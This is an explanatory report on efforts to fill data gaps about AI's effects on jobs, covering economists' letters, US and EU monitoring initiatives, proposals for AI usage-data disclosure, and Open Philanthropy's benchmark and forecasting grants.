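The changes that economists are looking for may be smaller than that. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Brynjolfsson's payroll dashboard shows employment in this group shrinking by more than 4% a year. The survey would need about eight times its present sample to reduce its margin of error to 4%. Averaging the results over a year would cost far less but would delay the answer. It would also reduce the error only to a limited extent, because the survey interviews the same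 households several times. The dashboard covers 4.6 million workers, so sampling error is a much smaller problem there.

A larger sample also can't make up for a low response rate if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose 70% of workers respond, and 30% of them use AI, compared with half of those who don't respond. The true rate is 36%, but the survey will show about 30% however large the sample is. If the department could afford only one of the two improvements, it would have to decide whether it was more concerned about random error or bias, and the economists gave no advice on this.

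Their request about O\*NET was vaguer. They called the database critical for studying which tasks make up a job, and asked the department to invest in it and improve it. They could have asked specifically for faster updates, which the National Academies' second committee had found too slow.

The economists gave two reasons for wanting detailed data quickly. First, governments could respond sooner. If many retail workers over fifty lost their jobs to AI, for instance, officials could adapt the safety net to them. Second, officials could plan what they would do if, say, AI and robots suddenly improved enough to replace many factory workers. Such scenario planning needs detailed data because the effects would vary by region, income and education.

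The letter contains no cost estimates or order of priority. A month before the letter, President Trump had fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after several disappointing jobs reports, according to HR Brew (2025). The signatories didn't mention the firing, perhaps because they were asking his administration for help.

### "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement of July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when it came out on 13 July, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories. The Decoder lists Acemoglu, Bernanke and Joseph Stiglitz, who had all signed the 2025 letter, among them.

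Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the whole text, which is a few sentences long and does not contain the word "data". The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "understand the economics of transformative AI" and to build institutions that steer AI towards helping people.

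Lichtenberg nevertheless read the statement as a demand for "the infrastructure to see clearly". The organisers' comments give this reading some support. Cunningham, who works at METR, said that economists were "driving in the fog" and called for a coordinated effort to bring clarity. (Lichtenberg attributes the remark to Korinek, but the organisers' release attributes it to Cunningham.) Still, an official reading the statement would learn only that many leading economists are worried. It contains a very broad open question but no mention of specific missing data.

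Axios says the statement drew wide agreement because it was short and vague. This seems right, since people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson signed it. A request for a larger household survey would probably have drawn fewer signatures but been more useful to the people who run the survey.

The economist John Cochrane objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. His objection is to steering, and if anything it supports collecting data first. Acemoglu's reply was also about steering. He thinks that AI companies are trying to displace people from meaningful work and that redirecting these companies is the first priority, which is also compatible with supporting better statistics.

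### The ranking in Brussels

In June 2026, the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, brought together economists, civil servants and people from civil society groups to rank measures of how AI is changing the labour market. The organisers wanted the ranking as a basis for a proposal for EU-wide monitoring, and they described the results in Social Europe, an online magazine. The table shows the four indicators that participants ranked highest, along with the main difficulty in using each one.

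| Indicator | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in junior job vacancies | Firms hiring fewer beginners, before any layoffs | Vacancies also fall when the economy weakens |
| AI exposure and adoption by occupation | Where AI could affect work, and where people already use it | These are two quantities, and they can differ greatly |
| Changes in firms' structure due to AI | Merged teams or fewer junior posts | Somebody has to establish that AI was the cause |
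| Labour's share of GDP | Income moving from workers to owners of capital | It has many other causes |

There is a good reason to rank vacancies near the top in Europe. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) argued in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, a European Policy Centre brief from March, that collective bargaining protects many Europeans who already have jobs. Firms there may therefore respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which a count of layoffs would not show.

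Exposure and adoption would have been better as separate entries. Economists already have plenty of exposure measures, but they conflict. Lichtenberg cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who compared five of them. The measures based on what AI could do gave higher scores than those based on actual use, and the five differed most for jobs that people often call at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Data on adoption by occupation, however, are largely missing. A statistical office can't tell from a high rank for the pair which of the two the participants wanted.

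European statisticians would also first have to agree on how to classify occupations. Goodger and colleagues used an EU household survey with 700,000 observations. Malta and Slovenia sort jobs into only 10 broad groups in that survey, while the other countries use 34, so the researchers warn against directly comparing those two countries' results with the rest.

Data on labour's share of GDP are already available but hard to interpret. Suppose an economy produces €100 billion a year and pays €60 billion of it to workers. If AI raises output to €110 billion and total pay stays the same, labour's share falls from 60% to about 55%, even if nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. A jump in energy companies' profits could also lower the share. Participants pointed out that the top four indicators differ greatly in how reliable their sources are and how firmly anyone can attribute a change to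 AI.

The organisers' account includes no scores and doesn't explain how they chose the participants or combined their opinions. Readers therefore can't tell whether vacancies came first by a wide margin or a single vote, or whether economists and campaigners had different priorities. The 2020 Delphi study had only a dozen raters in its scoring round, but it published enough detail for readers to judge how reliable its ranking was.

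The participants do not seem to have simply endorsed what one of the organisers already wanted. In March, Goodger and colleagues had asked Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to collect quarterly data on the replacement of labour by capital, wage polarisation, employment by sector and training. Of the participants' choices, only labour's share of GDP clearly resembles anything on that list. The organisers now also wanted more frequent data, with monthly figures on job postings and dashboards that update automatically.

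### A duty to share usage data

Most evidence on AI adoption comes from asking people and firms whether they use AI. AI companies have records of actual use, but the workshop's organisers argue that these companies gain when people assume AI will inevitably take over the workplace. The organisers propose a law requiring the companies to give researchers access to the records, so that researchers can compare them with survey answers. They model this on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, but want the access to AI companies' records to be continuous.

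The companies' records would be hard to combine because the same person may use several services. Suppose three AI companies report 10 million, 8 million and 6 million users at work in the same country. The total could be anywhere from 10 million, if everyone who uses the smaller services also uses the largest, to 24 million, if nobody uses more than one. Researchers would need either a way to match users across companies, which raises privacy problems, or a survey that asks people which services they use.

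Companies also don't necessarily know what job a user has, since a request for help with a spreadsheet could come from an accountant or a student. If a firm runs an openly available model on its own computers, the developer may have no record of the use. A duty on AI companies would therefore improve the adoption figures, but surveys would still be needed.

The obvious objections to such a duty are that conversations with AI contain personal and business secrets and that usage figures would help competitors. Researchers could largely avoid these problems by using totals for large groups. But they would lose some of the benefit, because they couldn't use totals to check whether a particular person's survey answer was accurate.

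U.S. senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced a voluntary version on 30 April 2026. The Senate's *S. 4476* (2026), the Workforce Transparency Act, would cover both developers and users of AI. The Labor Department and the statistical agencies would have 180 days from its passage to set up a process for collecting data from companies, which the department would publish in a database. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that companies would have to anonymise and aggregate their data, and that agencies could not treat a company less favourably for not taking part.

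Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill. Their support doesn't show what they think of compulsory disclosure, though a voluntary scheme leaves them more control over what they reveal.

Voluntary data can mislead even if every company reports honestly. Suppose there are 100 companies of equal size, of which 80 increased their staff by 2% after adopting AI and 20 cut theirs by 10%. Overall employment fell by 0.4%. If half of the growing companies report but only a tenth of the shrinking ones do, the database will contain 40 growing companies and 2 shrinking ones, and will show employment rising by 1.4%. The bill allows the department to go to court over deliberate misrepresentation, but that would not help when the error comes from which companies chose to report.

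Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley had already proposed a stricter measure, the AI Jobs Clarity Act, in the autumn of 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Compulsory reporting would prevent companies from opting out. But it would miss jobs that firms leave unfilled, and each company would have to judge for itself whether AI caused a layoff.

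### What the US government has done

The largest official project is the Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub, which is supposed to combine public and private data on AI adoption, productivity, and demand for jobs and skills. It should also provide regular analyses and plan for different scenarios, much as the economists wanted. Their letter can't have prompted the hub, because FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) traces the idea to President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, two months before the letter. The economists might still have influenced how the department developed it.

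In July 2026, the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page still described the project in the future tense. It listed 41 founding partners that had promised to share data and insights, including OpenAI, LinkedIn, Indeed, Walmart and Ramp. A department official said some of these companies had never shared such data with the government. Two important sources were not on the list: Anthropic, which publishes some of the most detailed data on how people use AI, and ADP, the payroll company behind Brynjolfsson's dashboard.

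The hub will be most useful to forecasters if the partners supply the same series every month and explain which people the data cover. However, the companies choose what to share and could stop sharing it. The hub also does not meet the economists' main request, because adding private data does not increase the size or response rate of the Current Population Survey.

The page gives no budget for the hub. In the *Department of Labor* chapter of its 2027 budget request, the White House asked Congress for $9.9 billion in discretionary funding for the department, 25.9% less than in 2026. The request covers the whole department, so it does not show what would happen to its statistics, but it is not encouraging for anyone who wants a larger household survey.

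In the 2026 spending law, Congress encouraged but did not require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, including the jobs it creates and destroys. In March 2026, a group of senators from both parties used this provision to press the Labor Department, the bureau and the Census Bureau for better data. Axios' *Bipartisan senators want better data on AI job disruption* (2026) names Warner, Hawley, Jim Banks and Maggie Hassan among them.

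The senators' letter, which Senator Young's office published, is closer to a work plan than the economists' letter. They asked the agencies to add questions on AI to existing surveys, link data across agencies, use standard occupational categories and publish more often. They named the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of job openings, and a long-running survey that follows a sample of young Americans.

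The economists may have influenced the senators. Both groups asked for "high-quality" and "timely" data, and both singled out the Current Population Survey. However, those terms are common, and the survey is the best known of its kind. The senators said they were writing because of the spending law, and their request to link data across agencies goes beyond anything in the economists' letter.

The Labor Department told FedScoop that it was reviewing the senators' letter. In late July, two senators were still pushing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). In August, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's brief on federal sources still listed gaps, including yes-or-no questions on adoption and data sets that nobody could link together.

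In November 2025, two months after the economists' letter, the Census Bureau broadened its fortnightly question about firms' use of AI. The letter probably didn't prompt the change, because the economists had written to a different department about a different survey, and two months is very little time to draft, test and approve a new question.

The Labor Department has also agreed to work with the National Science Foundation on research into how AI is changing jobs, as ExecutiveGov's *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative* reports. The agreement also covers AI literacy and training, so it is unclear how much of the effort will go into measurement.

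### What European governments have done

Europe had several monitoring bodies before the Brussels workshop. Germany's labour ministry has an AI Observatory that develops indicators, and France has a similar project, LaborIA. An international network of such observatories, launched at the Paris AI Action Summit, connects work by about a dozen countries, the EU, the OECD and the International Labour Organization. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, publishes dashboards on vacancies and skills, but the workshop's organisers complain that some still show figures from 2024.

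The organisers want a permanent EU body, modelled on the UK's AI Economics Institute, in the European Commission's employment department. They chose that department for its expertise in labour policy, but they also want help from the EU's AI Office, whose technical staff could interpret the companies' usage data. There is no sign that the workshop or either group of economists played any part in creating the British institute.

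So far the Commission has promised only a high-level expert group on AI's effects on the labour market, announced on 22 July 2026, according to mind's *EU* (2026). The group will develop long-term scenarios and identify better tools for monitoring and early warning. This partly meets the workshop's demand for monitoring, but it involves no new data collection and places no duty on AI companies.

The workshop may have influenced the announcement, which came only weeks later, since civil servants had taken part. But the Commission was publishing a progress report on its whole social policy, which it can hardly have planned in a few weeks. It was also already under pressure from the European Parliament, which in late 2025 had asked it for a proposal on AI in the workplace and warned that entry-level jobs might disappear. The workshop is more likely to influence what the expert group does next,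 since the group has to choose indicators and the organisers can offer four.

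## How funders use lists of missing data

A private funder needs no new law or budget vote to pay for missing data, so it could act on a list within months. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a good test case because it commissioned the long list of 2023. Its authors recommended that Open Philanthropy feed their questions into forecasting and research work. In November 2023, a month before the list became public, Open Philanthropy invited proposals on tests of AI *agents* (systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser) and on the real-world effects of language models.

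### Two calls for proposals

In its call for agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests could not settle whether agents would soon outperform professionals. Most benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions. The few tests for agents mostly used games or simple web errands, and even perfect performance on the errands would not show how close an agent was to doing a job. Open Philanthropy expected to give $300,000 to $3 million per project. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

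The funder wanted tasks from real professions, including some that would take an expert a few hours or more and where an agent's success would clearly matter. To get them, it would accept tests that were expensive, had only ten or twenty tasks, or needed people to judge the results.

It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, which matters to anyone extending a trend. Suppose an agent has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 11% of such tasks. At 95% per step, it will complete 60%. A forecaster who saw only the completion rate would see a sudden jump, while giving credit for each correct step would show a rise from 80% to 95%.

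The call on real-world effects, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, was much broader and reads almost like a list of data gaps. Open Philanthropy had seen informal surveys of how people used language models, but no rigorous polls with random sampling. It also wanted randomised trials of productivity, interviews with people deploying agents, and figures on AI revenue, users, chip production and data centre construction. It was especially interested in forecasts of what would happen in the world if models reached certain benchmark scores.

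This call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, less than a tenth of what the benchmarks received. Open Philanthropy had warned applicants that it expected these proposals to vary more in how well they served its priorities, and that it would probably reject more of them. The smaller total therefore doesn't show that it thought data on real-world effects were worth so much less, since data can also stay missing because nobody submits a convincing plan to collect them.

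### What the grants paid for

These seven grants account for about $9.5 million of the $25 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Work to test |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research |
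| Princeton University | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web tasks of software engineers, managers and accountants |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Forecasting |

More than half of this money went to cybersecurity, through Open Philanthropy's grants to Stanford and New York University. Security matters to forecasters of catastrophes, but it has little bearing on most people's jobs. The most useful project for a labour economist is probably the one at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy paid for a test based on three occupations.

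Three of the grants concern research and software, which bear on whether AI will speed up its own development. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Algorithmic Research Group addressed that question directly. Open Philanthropy also funded the Princeton benchmark, led by Karthik Narasimhan, which covers software engineering, a field that already had more tests than most. Its grant to the Center for Open Science supported a test of whether models can judge and repeat other people's studies and conduct their own.

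The smallest grant was below the range given in the call for proposals. Open Philanthropy gave it to the Forecasting Research Institute to work with Jacob Steinhardt's lab on a test of how well language models forecast. The institute's ForecastBench probably came out of this work.

Benchmarks can also speed up the progress they measure, because developers can use them to improve their agents. Open Philanthropy considered this risk before issuing the call and decided that the benefits outweighed it.

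The smaller call funded more varied work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities*, the research organisation of that name received $115,887 for surveys and interviews about how various groups use language models, close to the work requested in the call. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $125,000 to define tests for AI abilities that would cross a "red line" and to forecast the results.

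When it closed the call, Open Philanthropy said the grants included funding for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. This is very likely the panel for which it gave the institute $1,071,000. If so, more than half of the money went to one project. The institute now runs such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its forecasts show what experts expect but can't replace measurements of what has happened.

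### Where the ideas came from

The best evidence that this kind of research influences funding is in the footnotes to Open Philanthropy's benchmark call. They cite a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and forecasters debate catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% among the most worried third of participants and 0.01% among the least worried third. But both groups expected similar scores on two well-known benchmarks by 2030, so those scores would do little to settle the disagreement.

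Another footnote cited a crux from the institute's adversarial collaboration: whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. The median forecast was 28.3% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics, who would become more worried if such abilities were found. Open Philanthropy took this as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change people's minds.

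Open Philanthropy had helped pay for this research. Its grants to the institute include $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI, and a $75,000 prize for the write-up of the tournament. It then paid others to collect some of the evidence that the researchers had identified as important.

There is less evidence that the 2023 list influenced either call. Neither call cites it, although Open Philanthropy had commissioned it and may have seen drafts. One of its top-rated questions was whether a better test than question-and-answer benchmarks would exist by 2029, and the benchmark call was an attempt to create one. But many researchers were complaining about benchmarks by then, and Open Philanthropy cited several of them. The list's authors had also suggested offering bounties for rough estimates, but neither call offered any.

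### Money without a call

Open Philanthropy has given Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute far more in total than it spent through the two calls. Epoch AI lists nine grants between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling $47.8 million, of which the latest accounts for $22.7 million. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* describes two grants to the institute in February 2025, worth $10.08 million over three years, for work that includes identifying early warning signs of catastrophe.

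Most of this funding is general support, which lets Epoch decide what to study. Epoch's staff have written lists of missing data themselves, so such a list could affect how Epoch spends millions of dollars even if the funder never reads it. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Only about $3.4 million of Epoch's total, or 7%, has a more specific purpose listed on its grant page. The largest part is $2.74 million that Epoch received in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. Open Philanthropy asked in 2023 for data on the construction of data centres, but by 2026 it had many other reasons to want that data.

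It can be hard to tell whether a list of missing data came out before a grant, because sources can disagree about the grant's date. Epoch dates one grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates it to February 2025 in its record *Epoch AI*.

The table rates the links between lists, calls and grants. A link counts as documented if the funder's own text names the earlier work.

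| Earlier work | What the money paid for | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's tournament and adversarial collaboration | Agent benchmarks | Documented |
| Long list of 2023 | Agent benchmarks | Plausible |
| Long list of 2023 | Research on real-world effects | Unknown |
| Call on real-world effects | Rethink Priorities' surveys | Documented |
| Call on real-world effects | Epoch's data centre tracker | Plausible |
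| Lists by Epoch's staff | Epoch's general support | Unknown |

A documented link doesn't prove that the earlier work changed the decision. Open Philanthropy might have funded harder benchmarks even without the tournament.

Open Philanthropy has since opened another call for proposals. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offers grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on harder benchmarks for catastrophic risks, better evaluation methods, and outside testers' access to models. Access matters because a benchmark is of little use to forecasters if companies won't let outsiders run it on their best models.

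### Value and cost

A funder that simply works down a list from the most valuable item can waste money. In a hypothetical example, a funder has $1 million and three possible projects.

| Project | Cost | Value | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 10 units | 10 |
| B | $500,000 | 6 units | 12 |
| C | $500,000 | 5 units | 10 |

A funder who ranks by value funds A and gets 10 units of value. A funder who ranks by value per dollar funds B first. A and C are tied for second, but the funder can afford only C after funding B, and gets 11 units in total.

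Value per dollar can also mislead when a project can't be partly funded. If C cost $600,000, a funder that started with B would have $500,000 left, which isn't enough for another project. It would get 6 units instead of the 10 it could have had from A. When there are only a few candidates, comparing every affordable combination is safer.

B and C together are only slightly better than A, so small changes can reverse the choice. If B and C partly answer the same question and are worth only 9 units together, the funder should choose A. It should also choose A if B has a one-in-five chance of producing nothing, because B and C would then be worth 9.8 units on average.

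The lists rarely contain the numbers a funder needs to compare a project's value with its cost. AI Impacts estimated hours of work for its hardware projects, and the 2020 Delphi panel scored feasibility, but the stars in the 2023 list rate only importance. A call for proposals partly solves this, because applicants must describe the work and its cost. The funder still has to estimate the project's value and consider whether someone else would pay for it anyway.

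### When AI companies pay

Anthropic's Economic Futures Program funds research on AI's economic effects, including those of Anthropic's own products. Even if every study is honest, the company can shape what people learn by choosing which studies to fund. Suppose it receives ten good proposals on productivity and ten on job losses, and funds eight of the first group and two of the second. The published research will contain much more evidence about productivity than about job losses.

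When a company funds research, a guarantee that researchers can publish whatever they find protects only the studies that get funded. It would help more if people outside the company chose the projects and if the topics of rejected projects were published. Researchers also need equal access to the company's data. If Anthropic gave detailed usage records only to the researchers it pays, nobody else could check their results.

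Epoch has a similar conflict of interest with several companies. It lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. This includes developing its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, for OpenAI, which reports its own models' scores on it. When choosing partners, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable and whether the work will be public. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements.

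These are sensible rules, but Epoch's page doesn't list how much each company paid, so a reader can't tell how badly losing OpenAI as a client would hurt it. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that it would then have more money if AI took off, when its work would matter most. These investments also give it a modest financial interest in the industry's success.

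AI companies keep some influence over research even when philanthropies fund it. Anthropic agreed to give researchers funded through the benchmark call free access to its latest public model. OpenAI offered to consider higher usage limits or special access, subject to its approval. Researchers may hesitate to publish results that embarrass a company if they need its goodwill to run their next test.

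Philanthropies also have conflicts of interest. Ajeya Cotra, who led the benchmark call, is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began. Open Philanthropy disclosed this because it had named METR's tasks as an example of an eligible project. Percy Liang commented on a draft of the call and then led the Stanford project, the largest in the table of grants. These ties are a good reason to have people with no stake in the grants review the proposals. They aren't evidence of favouritism, because in a small field the people who know which data are missing are often the ones best able to collect them.

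### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* called for an end to much of this spending. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The critic had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year.

The critic estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and thinks this should have produced visible results by now. Donors to other causes can point to hens living outside cages or lives saved from malaria, but the critic knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Much of the money also went to platforms and tools, whereas funders who valued forecasts would have paid people to answer important questions. The critic suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because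 people in the movement enjoy it as a game.

The total is rough. In the comments on the post, the Swift Centre, which does forecasting for organisations, denied the critic's claim that it had received millions in funding. The critic, who had added up figures from funders' spreadsheets, accepted the correction.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, agreed with many of the criticisms. He wrote that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that he was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future. But he said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, mostly in ways it could not make public. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with Epoch or a policy think tank than with a charity whose results are easy to count. He also expected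 AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

One of his few public examples was the benchmark call. He said the institute had been told that its tournament played a role, and the footnotes support this. If the tournament made the $25 million in grants 10% more useful, the gain would be $2.5 million, which could easily justify one tournament. It would take 40 such successes to justify $100 million.

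The critic replied that people who work in forecasting should assume they overrate it. Another commenter pointed out that informing a policy is not the same as improving it. Rosenberg answered that the institute had shown its funders the confidential details and had them assess the value of its work. The funders are better informed than anyone on the forum, but they chose to spend the money and may be reluctant to conclude that they wasted it.

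The critic's case is strongest against platforms and betting markets, which private investors now fund heavily. It is weaker against data collection, because even an economist who has never looked at a prediction market can use a survey of how people use AI at work or a realistic test of what AI agents can do.

Open Philanthropy could test the value of forecasts and lists of missing data with fairly little effort. Before commissioning the next list or forecast, its staff could write down which grants they expect to make. After reading it, they could record which of those grants they changed and why.
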